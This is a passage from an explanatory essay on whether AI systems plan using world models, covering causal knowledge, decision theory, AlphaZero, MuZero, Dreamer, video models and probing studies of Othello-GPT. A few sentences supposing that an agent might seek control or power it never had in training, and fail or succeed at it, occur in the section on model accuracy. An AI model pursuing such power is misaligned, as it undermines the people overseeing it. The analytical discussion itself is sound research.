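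The assumption that a decision has no effect on the environment is awkward for this question, since a planner's actions are supposed to change the world. Richens and Everitt made it mainly to simplify the proofs and expected the result to hold without it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment. But the algorithm in their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, takes the immediate effects of the decision as already known. In one of their examples, an agent controls a garden sprinkler. Given how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, the algorithm would use the agent's behaviour to recover how likely rain is in each month. This work extends the earlier result, but the algorithm recovers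 the rest of the environment by assuming the immediate effects of the agent's own actions, which are what Carlsmith's clause is about.

The theorem also requires good performance after *every* local change, which presumably no person or machine achieves. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have less causal knowledge, but still some. For real systems, then, the theorem supports the claim that more robustness requires more causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that any particular system has much of either.

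### Why new goals require less than new environments

An agent can also face a new goal in an environment that stays the same. This case, which Richens and colleagues consider in their 2025 theorem on general agents, requires less causal knowledge. With an accurate transition function, P(s′ | s, do(a)), the agent can plan for whatever goal it is given without knowing how the different parts of a state affect one another.

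A program that manages a server might have only one available action, moving jobs to another machine. Each time it does so, both the temperature and the number of errors fall, so it can use this action to meet a request for a cooler server or for fewer errors. But it can't predict whether better air conditioning would also reduce errors. It would if heat causes the errors, but not if heavy load causes both the heat and the errors. The effects of moving jobs are the same in both cases, so the program can't use them to determine which is true. Nayebi notes this limit formally: the transition function doesn't in general reveal causal relations between variables that belong to the same state.

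Richens and Everitt show that the best policies for one goal across every change of environment determine the whole causal model, and so contain enough information to work out the best policy for any other goal. But being able to reach every goal in a single environment doesn't give an agent the whole causal model.

Carlsmith's condition refers only to actions and outcomes, so the less demanding kind of knowledge seems enough to meet it. Arguments about power may require more, because gaining power largely means becoming able to take new actions. An agent that has only moved jobs between machines has no record of what would happen if it controlled the air conditioning. It could foresee the benefit of that control only if it knew how temperature affects the things it cares about, which is the second, more demanding kind of knowledge.

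### When ordinary prediction is enough

A planner can often do without Pearl's distinction, because the two probabilities are equal if the planner can see everything that influenced the recorded decisions. If the server planner knows which servers were already failing before the operators decided whether to restart them, it can compare the outage rate of 40% for failing servers that were restarted with the 80% for those that were not, and choose correctly. The probabilities are also equal if the recorded decisions were random. If the operators had tossed a coin each time, 20% of the servers in each group would have been failing, and the outage rates in the logs would be 12% for restarted servers and 20% for the rest.

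Much of reinforcement learning works under one of these conditions. The transition function looks like an ordinary conditional probability, but as Ortega and colleagues explain, people in the field treat the action as a label that selects which distribution applies, not as evidence. The notation therefore already means what Pearl writes with do(·).

Ortega and colleagues add that self-delusion should matter little when the observations are highly informative about the hidden state. Suppose the server has a warning light that is on in 95% of failing cases and 5% of healthy ones, and the operators still respond to the true state. When the light is on, restarting cuts the risk of an outage from 67% to 34%. But in the logs, among cases with the light on, outages follow 39% of restarts and only 31% of decisions not to restart, so the planner would still wrongly choose not to restart. If the light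 were right 99% of the time, outages in the logs would follow 40% of restarts and 60% of decisions not to restart, and the planner would choose correctly. This is a hard case because the operators' choices depend heavily on the hidden state, but it shows that a fairly accurate signal may not be enough.

A system can also learn about interventions by watching or reading about other people's. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation of an expert. The expert's task had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed each time. It first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a target variable as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but was sometimes the strongest influence on E in the tests. The agent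 experimented as the expert had, found the new link, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best policy than to rules based on correlation. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to test only the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen those five together.

Imitation led to delusion in the example of the prize and the frog because the expert with the boxes had private knowledge. The expert with the five variables started with no such knowledge and acted only on what it discovered in plain view, so no hidden factor connected its actions with their results.

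Lampinen and colleagues use their results to answer Pearl, who argued in 2018 that systems which only fit observed data can learn only associations. They point out that much written text reports interventions, and that experimental results are still experimental evidence when someone reads about them. A system that only reads can't tell from a thousand entries in the operators' logs whether restarting servers helps, but it can tell from one maintenance report that says "we restarted servers at random for a month, and outages fell from 20% to 12%".

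Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In each puzzle, one feature of some objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which choice earned a reward, and the model could experiment to find out which feature mattered. After four worked examples involving two of the features, it could solve puzzles in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The causal systems in all these experiments were small and simple, and the agents had to be able to experiment during the test. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models will generally develop more robust causal strategies if they are further trained on the results of their own actions, as many language models in use have been.

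### The evidential reply

Some philosophers deny that a rational planner needs the do-operator. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome *given that the agent performs it*, which is calculated from ordinary conditional probabilities. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose based on what its actions cause. An evidential planner has a good answer to the server example, even though the example seems to clearly favor causal decision theory.

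The 29% figure is the wrong conditional probability for the planner to use. It is the probability of an outage given that an operator who could see the server's condition ordered a restart. The planner can't see the condition, so its own decision to restart is no evidence that the server is failing. Given all the information available to the planner, including how it makes decisions, the probability that the server is failing is 20% whatever the planner does. The conditional probability of an outage is then 12% with a restart and 20% without, the same as in the adjustment formula.

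This has a formal counterpart. Richens and Everitt mention that one can add a variable to a causal graph to represent outside control of another variable, and then calculate the effect of an intervention by conditioning on the added variable. In the logs, the added variable would be a column that records whether the operators or the planner ordered each restart. Nayebi cites philosophical work from 2026 by Herrmann and colleagues that explores a similar way to reduce intervention to ordinary probability. A causal theorist may object that the planner still has to know that its choice is independent of the failing state, and that this is causal knowledge. An evidential theorist will say that it is an ordinary judgement about probabilities.

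Evidential and causal decision theory disagree when an action remains evidence of something it doesn't cause. Suppose the planner runs on the server it looks after, and the fault that makes the server fail also makes the planner more inclined to restart it. Deciding to restart is then evidence of the fault, although restarting still helps. The usual evidential response is that the planner could notice its inclination before acting, after which the action would give it no further evidence of the fault. That response is less convincing in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. An extremely reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. Evidential theorists generally take only the closed box, while causal theorists take both, because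 the choice can't change what is already inside. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) extends both theories to agents that make a series of decisions.

The dispute matters less for Carlsmith's clause than it may seem. On either theory, a planner in a case like the server's must arrive at 12% and 20%, and one that arrives at 29% and 7% has made a mistake. The theories differ only in how they describe the knowledge the planner uses to reach the correct figures.

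### Tests of language models

If a test question comes with a causal graph and all the probabilities, a language model can answer it by putting numbers into the adjustment formula. Working out which variables belong in the formula is harder. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) tests this harder task with 744 peer-reviewed social science studies. Models must reason about the effects of real policies, and about the assumptions needed to identify those effects, without being given a graph or equations. The paper reports that its own system improves significantly on leading reasoning models.

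A model tested on published studies may recall their conclusions from training instead of working them out. Even if it doesn't, a good score would show only that it can reason about interventions when asked. Like Agent 2 at the fork, it might have the right answer and still act out of habit.

*ACED-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing what Carlsmith's clause requires, since it evaluates how language-model agents acquire causal evidence and then act on it. In the server example, such a test would give an agent the logs without the column for the failing state and let it restart the server. Before settling on a policy, a capable agent would ask what the operators had been looking at, or restart the server at random for a while and compare the results.

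## Do game simulators and learned latent dynamics both count?

Carlsmith counts both AlphaZero and MuZero as planners, although programmers gave AlphaZero the exact rules of its games and MuZero learned its model from play. Both programs, and later systems that learned from images and video, show how much a model can leave out or get wrong and still be useful for planning.

### AlphaZero: searching with the exact rules

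AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using a simulator, which applies the rules, and a neural network. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, reflecting how promising the move looks, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained the network entirely on games that the program played against itself (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

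To choose a move, AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the present position by running many simulations, each with four steps:

1. *Selection.* The program follows moves already in the tree. At each position it takes the move *a* with the highest score, where score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)). Q(a) is the average value found so far after that move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The number c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with N.
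2. *Expansion.* When the path leaves the tree, the simulator works out the new position and the program adds it.
3. *Evaluation.* The network estimates the value of the new position and the probabilities of the moves from it. If the game is over, the rules give the actual result instead.
4. *Backup.* The program updates the average value and the count for every move along the path.

Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 0.8 and a pawn move 0.2. After nine simulations, the program has tried the knight eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and the pawn once, with a value of 0.6. The scores are 0.83 for the knight and 0.98 for the pawn, so the next simulation tries the pawn. If this simulation gives a value of only 0.4, the pawn's average falls to 0.5 and its score to 0.76, and the search returns to the knight. The formula therefore favours moves that have done well,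 but also promising moves that the program has hardly explored. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often.

The search makes the program much stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network alone, playing its highest-probability move, was rated 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, the program was rated 5,185. A gap of 200 points corresponds to winning 75% of games, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that defeated the European champion in 2015, but part of its strength also came from search, because training adjusts the network's probabilities to match the moves that the search selected.

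Even with exact rules, AlphaZero has to learn part of what it predicts. The rules determine the position after its own move, but the position at its next turn also depends on the opponent's reply. AlphaZero simulates both sides with its own network, so the simulated opponent in effect plays as AlphaZero would, and AlphaZero cannot represent a particular opponent's bad habits.

### MuZero: learning the rules that planning needs

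Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned model. MuZero has three functions:

- The *representation function* turns past observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers inside the network.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the expected reward and the next hidden state.
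- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value.

MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but it uses the dynamics function instead of the rules. The environment still provides the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the imagined ones, so MuZero learns not to search moves that never occur in its games. Its search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

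In training, the program feeds the model the actions taken over five consecutive steps of recorded play. At each step, it compares the model's predictions of the reward, the move probabilities and the value with their targets. The reward target is the reward received, and the target for the move probabilities is how often the search tried each move. The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari video games, it is the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. Training does not require the hidden state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

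MuZero nevertheless played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. Its learned model also worked as well as the exact rules when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. MuZero beat the previous best program, which had no model, in 42 of 57 Atari games. But search mattered less in Atari than in Go. Scores improved only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at about 100, and MuZero played well even when it chose moves from its network without looking ahead.

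### Wrong about the world, right about value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a model can omit so much. They call two models *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v that assign a number to each state, if both give the same answer for

E[ r + γv(s′) ]

under every policy and function in the sets. Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The models can disagree about where an action leads as long as these averages agree.

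In the example of the two routes, B leads to the halfway state with probability 0.9, and that state is worth 0.8, so B is worth 0.72. A model could instead have B lead straight to the goal with probability 0.72 and otherwise fail. This model would be wrong about what B does but would give B the right value, so a planner that used it would make the right choice.

The error matters when C or the goal changes. If C deteriorates, a planner with the true model switches to A. In the false model, B never passes through the halfway state, so B's value stays at 0.72 and the planner makes the same mistake as the agent with a table of stored values. If someone asks the planner to reach the halfway state and stop there, B has no chance of success in the false model, but its true probability of success is 0.9.

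A model that must give the right values for more goals can make fewer such errors. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. In the example, one extra goal is enough. To give the right value for the halfway goal, the model must send B to the halfway state with probability 0.9. Because B's total value is 0.72, the model then can't give B any probability of going straight to the original goal.

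When an agent has a single goal, many false models can remain. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues prove that any model that gives the correct long-run value of every policy is enough to find the best one, even if the model is completely wrong about features that don't affect value, such as the background of an image. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training method can be understood as reducing the error in these values. The guarantee may fail if the model is wrong about the value of even one policy, since that policy might be the best one.

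### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar plans

MuZero learns from games it plays itself, so it sees little of what other policies would lead to. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects its model in three simple environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents in each and compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned.

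The predictions were almost perfect for one or two steps of the agent's usual behaviour. The errors grew as the sequences got longer, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training, and as the sequences became less typical of the agent. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner using such a model could miss an improvement because the model underestimates its value.

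He and colleagues then tested how well the model supported planning. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model and removed the learned move probabilities that normally guide the search. This search worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two, although the same search with the true rules did much better. With the move probabilities restored, planning did modestly better than the network alone on the pole and spacecraft tasks, and no better in Breakout. The learned probabilities seem to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

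This doesn't contradict the result in Go, where MuZero searched using its learned probabilities and value network. He and colleagues studied small tasks and a standard version of MuZero, and they caution against generalising to methods with extra training objectives. But their findings suggest that strong play doesn't show that a program accurately models situations it usually avoids. They speculate that much of MuZero's success comes from the model helping the network represent values and policies better, rather than from planning.

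### Is it a model of the world?

If a reward counts as an outcome, MuZero's model clearly links actions to outcomes. During a search, the program also compares the predicted results of different actions and uses them to choose one. It therefore satisfies both parts of Carlsmith's picture. Its hidden states don't have to resemble a board, just as Kelvin's machine could predict tides without resembling the sea.

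But Craik also wanted a model to share the "relation-structure" of what it imitates, and value equivalence guarantees only that the totals are correct, as in the false model of B. A model that is correct only about value describes what matters for one objective and may be useless for another. It can support planning in the situations it covers, but concluding that an agent that plans also understands what its actions do requires separate evidence.

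Designers can also train the model to predict what happens next, as well as how much it is worth. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, does this by adding a penalty when the predicted hidden state differs from the one the network computes from the next real observation, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

### Dreamer: using the model before acting

The Dreamer programs also predict hidden states, but use the predictions mainly for training. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes the world model of the third version, DreamerV3, which learns to predict the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode will continue, given the actions so far. The model must also reconstruct the image from the hidden state, so it has to keep details that may be irrelevant to reward.

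The program then trains inside the model. Starting from a remembered state, it picks an action with its current policy, predicts the next hidden state and reward, and repeats this for several steps. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each state, and the policy learns to favour actions with better predicted results. When Dreamer plays, the policy chooses an action from the current hidden state without comparing imagined futures.

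This method can produce long and complicated behaviour. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. When the researchers stopped different training signals from shaping DreamerV3's internal codes, its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on learning to predict rewards and values.

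Dreamer arguably acts on the basis of a model. Carlsmith's description allows a system to select whole policies, and Dreamer's policy was shaped by predictions about where actions would lead. Similarly, someone who rehearses a speech at home has planned it, even if she delivers it without thinking about alternatives. Dreamer also uses part of its model while it plays, because the hidden state combines the latest image with a memory of what came before.

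However, the training process did the selecting, and a policy trained this way will keep choosing B after C deteriorates unless its training prepared it for the change. Under the argument from training, too many systems would also count as planners. Engineers might tune a thermostat by testing thousands of settings in a simulated building, but the installed thermostat would still not be a planner.

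Zhu describes this kind of training as "amortized" optimisation, meaning that the program plans in advance and stores the result in the policy. This suggests treating Dreamer differently depending on what the system includes. A Dreamer that keeps learning and retraining in its model while it operates selects policies for their predicted consequences, although it reacts more slowly than a program that searches before every move. A fixed Dreamer policy has to adapt to new information and new objectives by itself to pass the test. It may do well if its imagined experience included similar changes and it can observe that one has happened, but having been trained in a model doesn't establish that it can adapt.

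### Video models and robots

Newer systems learn more from recordings and less from their own trial and error. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded play. It practised inside a two-billion-parameter model and never interacted with the actual game during training. With a hundredth of the data, it did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from recordings. The model takes in up to 192 frames of video at a time. This limits how much of the past it can use directly, but doesn't measure how far ahead it can predict accurately.

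Dreamer 4 also did better than agents that only copied the recorded players. Copying worked better when the agent started from the world model's internal representations than from those of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google. A world model can therefore improve behaviour without imagined practice, which fits He and colleagues' suggestion about MuZero.

Robots can use similar models to plan as they act. The robot encodes an image of the goal and searches for a series of actions whose predicted end state is close to it. According to Zhu, it usually does this by model predictive control, so that each new observation can correct earlier errors. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learns to predict internal codes instead of pixels. Its robotics version, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot data, according to *DUET-DINO* (2026). So little robot data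 is enough because the model can learn how scenes generally change by training on ordinary video without recorded actions. But *DUET-DINO* also says that existing models of this type mostly rely on a single external camera and struggle with the fine control of a robot arm.

Many video models are used for purposes other than planning at the moment of action. *DUET-DINO* cites WorldGym, which tests robot policies in generated video, and Ctrl-World, which ranks policies and generates imagined experience for further training. Google DeepMind's Genie learns from unlabelled video and lets a user control what happens next, but Zhu points out that its learned actions still have to be matched to commands that a real agent can carry out. Such a video generator is a simulator without an objective, and it becomes part of a planner only when something uses it to choose actions.

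Realistic images don't guarantee that a simulator is fit for planning. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026), which presents a video model for two-armed robots, warns that a model can generate a convincing video that departs from the commanded movement, misses the target object or confuses grasping with letting go. For planning, a blurry video in which the gripper opens when commanded would be more useful than a sharp one in which it closes.

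Some systems work in the opposite direction, first predicting a desirable future, such as a video of a cup arriving on a shelf, and then using an *inverse dynamics model* to infer which actions would produce it. Together the two models connect actions to outcomes, but this can fail because, as Zhu notes, the robot may be unable to bring about some predicted changes. For example, the video might come from a scene in which a person moved the cup.

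### How accurate must the model be?

Carlsmith sets no minimum accuracy for the world model, and a high one would make little sense. A traveller who drives to the wrong airport is still carrying out a plan, despite her false belief about her flight. Similarly, a system with a poor model is still planning if its predictions about its actions determine what it does. Accuracy affects whether the plan works and whether an observer can predict the system's behaviour from its objective without also knowing its mistakes.

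Planning can make those mistakes worse, because a planner picks the option with the highest predicted value, and some predictions are high only because the model is wrong. Suppose that 100 plans are all worth 0.5, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 0.75. With 10,000 plans, it will appear to be worth about 0.89, although it is still worth only 0.5. If one of the original 100 were really worth 0.6, the planner would still choose a different one about nine times in ten.

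Researchers call this *exploiting* the model's errors, though the planner need not recognise them as errors. A policy trained inside a model can do it too, by learning a trick that earns reward only in the model. Even exact rules don't prevent it entirely, because a program that can't search to the end of the game must estimate the value of positions. Silver and colleagues point out that traditional chess search, which assumes the best move by each side, passes the largest errors in these estimates back to the position where the program has to choose a move. AlphaZero averages the estimates over many positions, so its errors tend to cancel out.

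MuZero's learned move probabilities offer some protection against errors by steering the search away from unfamiliar plans. When He and colleagues removed them in the pole task, the search explored more unusual actions and ran into larger errors. But the probabilities also steer the search away from unusual plans that would have worked.

This matters for arguments about power because the relevant plans are likely to be unfamiliar. An agent that never controlled much during training would have little data on what happens when it does, and its model might be least accurate in those situations. It could overlook an opportunity that a better model would reveal, or overestimate its chances and make an attempt that fails. Carlsmith's definition would still count the failed attempt as planning.

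## How can one tell whether a network's weights hold a model of the world?

MuZero and Dreamer each have a distinct part that predicts the results of actions. A language model has no such part, so any world model it has is *implicit*, meaning that the knowledge is spread through the same weights that produce the text. Carlsmith's clause allows for implicit models, but claiming that a network has one still requires evidence. Correct outputs alone are not enough, since a network could produce them from memorised examples or from correlations that hold only in its training data.

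Researchers have three main ways to check. They can *probe* the network, which means trying to read the state of the world from its internal activity. They can edit that activity and see whether the outputs change to match. Or they can examine only the outputs and check whether, taken together, they fit a single consistent world. Most of this work uses games, maps and simulated physics, because researchers know their true state and rules.

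### Reading the board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the founding experiment, which uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc may change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

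Li and colleagues trained a small GPT network with eight layers to continue lists of Othello moves. The network treated the 60 playable squares as unrelated words. It never saw a board and was not told the rules or which squares were next to each other. One copy learned from about 112,000 games by tournament players, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction of the copy trained on random moves was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the tournament copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

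They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict something from a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes an input). Each probe predicted whether a square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the random-game network's best layer, but about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

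The comparison with the untrained network matters because a powerful probe might work out the board itself. The activations encode the moves, and a short program can derive the board from them. If the probe were computing the board by itself, it should have done about as well on the untrained network. Even so, Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe on the correct answers, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe, or the two together.

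Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of this doubt. They trained a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. It was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for a linear probe trained on colours. The network moves for black and white in turn, so a disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next. A probe for colour therefore has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong description of the board, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a representation.

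### Changing the board and watching the moves

Even a perfect probe shows only that a network contains the information. The network could encode the colour of every square and predict the next move without using those colours, much as Agent 2 at the fork had the information that A was better and still took B.

To find out whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues altered its activations partway through the computation until the probe's output showed one square changed. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. In 1,000 cases, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000, no legal game could reach the altered board, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are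 especially informative because such boards could not have appeared in training.

Nanda and colleagues achieved the same with a simpler edit, adding to the activations the "mine" or "yours" direction that their probe had found. After they changed a disc's colour, errors averaged 0.10. They also erased discs, with an average of 0.02 errors instead of 2.73.

The edits show that the represented board influences the network's predictions, but other factors may influence them too. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at least one layer before the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few empty squares remain and a larger share of them are legal moves. Editing the represented board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses several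 methods at once.

Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because it requires the network to adapt its behaviour sensibly when someone intervenes on its representation. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, a network needs a causal model to adapt to enough interventions, so researchers who assume it will adapt have already assumed much of what they wanted to prove.

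The warning seems less damaging to the Othello experiments, where the edits could have failed but mostly worked, because a successful edit is good evidence that the network uses a representation. The warning matters more when an edit fails, because the network may have no model, or it may have one and respond badly to a change that never occurred in training.

### From a board to the rules of the game

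Li and colleagues found a representation of a state, and Richens and colleagues cite the study as an example of the wider usage of "world model" that they reject.

Othello-GPT also shows some evidence of dynamics. To get from a list of moves to the right board, the network has to apply the effects of those moves. Nanda and colleagues also found that it encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When they removed the "flipped" signal from one of these discs, the predictions mostly changed to fit a board where that disc had not flipped, with average errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. Someone with a good probe could use the network as a simulator by adding a possible move to the list and reading off the resulting board.

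But these experiments don't show that the network does this on its own. It was trained to predict legal moves, not to win, and that doesn't require comparing where different moves would lead. Evidence that a network looks ahead has to come from other work, such as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a study of a chess program by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues.

Later work has broadened the evidence for state representations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one small network or of how its probes were trained. *Linear Spatial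 World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the claim, as its title indicates, from board games to space. A representation of where things are is still a state representation, so these results strengthen the case that networks encode the present state of a world but leave open how well they represent the way it changes.

### One algorithm or a thousand small rules?

A person who follows a game of Othello updates the board after each move by applying one general rule about trapped discs. In 2024, researchers who examined Othello-GPT neuron by neuron found that it used many narrow rules instead. One neuron, for example, responded when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. It then made the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron didn't apply this rule anywhere else on the board, and it was sometimes wrong, so later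 layers had to correct it. Hundreds of other neurons each recognised local patterns that made one particular square a legal move.

On this reading, Othello-GPT has a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that are each often right and together usually produce the correct board. The researchers considered this their best guess but couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm.

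Local rules may be the only practical way for a network like Othello-GPT to play. Updating the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a long series of small checks to someone who could see only the processor running it.

The useful question is therefore whether the rules are consistent as a whole. For predicting the network's behaviour, a thousand local rules that always give the right board are as good as one general rule. If they give the right board only in familiar positions, then in unfamiliar ones the network will behave differently from one that uses the general rule.

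### A taxi driver with an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test whether a network holds a world model using only its outputs. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point and destination from real taxi rides, then directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

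The networks did very well by ordinary standards. At least 96% of the routes they produced were possible, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest available. But legal next steps can be poor evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, where a move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

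A better test looks at longer continuations. Let L(q) be the set of all sequences of turns that are possible from state q, where the state is the driver's present intersection and destination. A network has fully recovered the map if, for every route s that leads to q,

L_network(s) = L(q)

where L_network(s) is the set of sequences that the network treats as possible after s. This gives two measures:

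- *Compression* takes two different routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both, because how the driver got there doesn't change which streets exist.
- *Distinction* takes two different states. The network should recognise continuations that are possible from one but not from the other.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Possible routes with 10% detours |
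|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The probe results show that a network can encode the current state well while modelling the dynamics poorly. A probe recovered the current intersection from the first network's activations 91% of the time, but in 90% of cases the network's predictions of which continuations were possible depended on the route taken to that intersection.

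Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a check, they took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate as the network's. The map from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors weren't just random.

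A network trained on shortest routes should give a low probability to a pointless turn even if it has learned that the street exists, so these measures may be unfair to it. The detours help to address this problem. At each step, Vafa and colleagues gave the network's chosen turn a fixed chance of being replaced with another legal one that left a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance per step, the share of the first network's routes that were possible fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so about a third of its routes would have met a detour. Nearly a third failed, so a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that met one. The random-walk network still completed 97% of its routes when detours replaced half of its turns.

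The best-known version of Othello-GPT, trained on random games, did well on the same tests. It scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and at least 96% of its games remained legal in every detour test. If this version relies on a bag of heuristics, together they form a nearly perfect model of the rules. The version trained on tournament games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and only 5% of its games remained legal when a tenth of its moves were replaced at random. It was trained on far fewer games, played by people who avoid bad moves, so its training data contained few examples of what happens after a bad move.

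Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it gave consistent judgements about which further clues were possible only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53% of the time. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can score perfectly on a task and still be inconsistent in this way.

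### Predicting orbits without Newton

A network might represent a world coherently for one task yet be unable to use that knowledge for another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving trained networks a small amount of data about a new task and examining how they generalised from it. A network that has learned the underlying state should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state, even on a new task.

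Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits and could predict where planets would be. Newton explained the orbits by a law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's description didn't cover. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as lists of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

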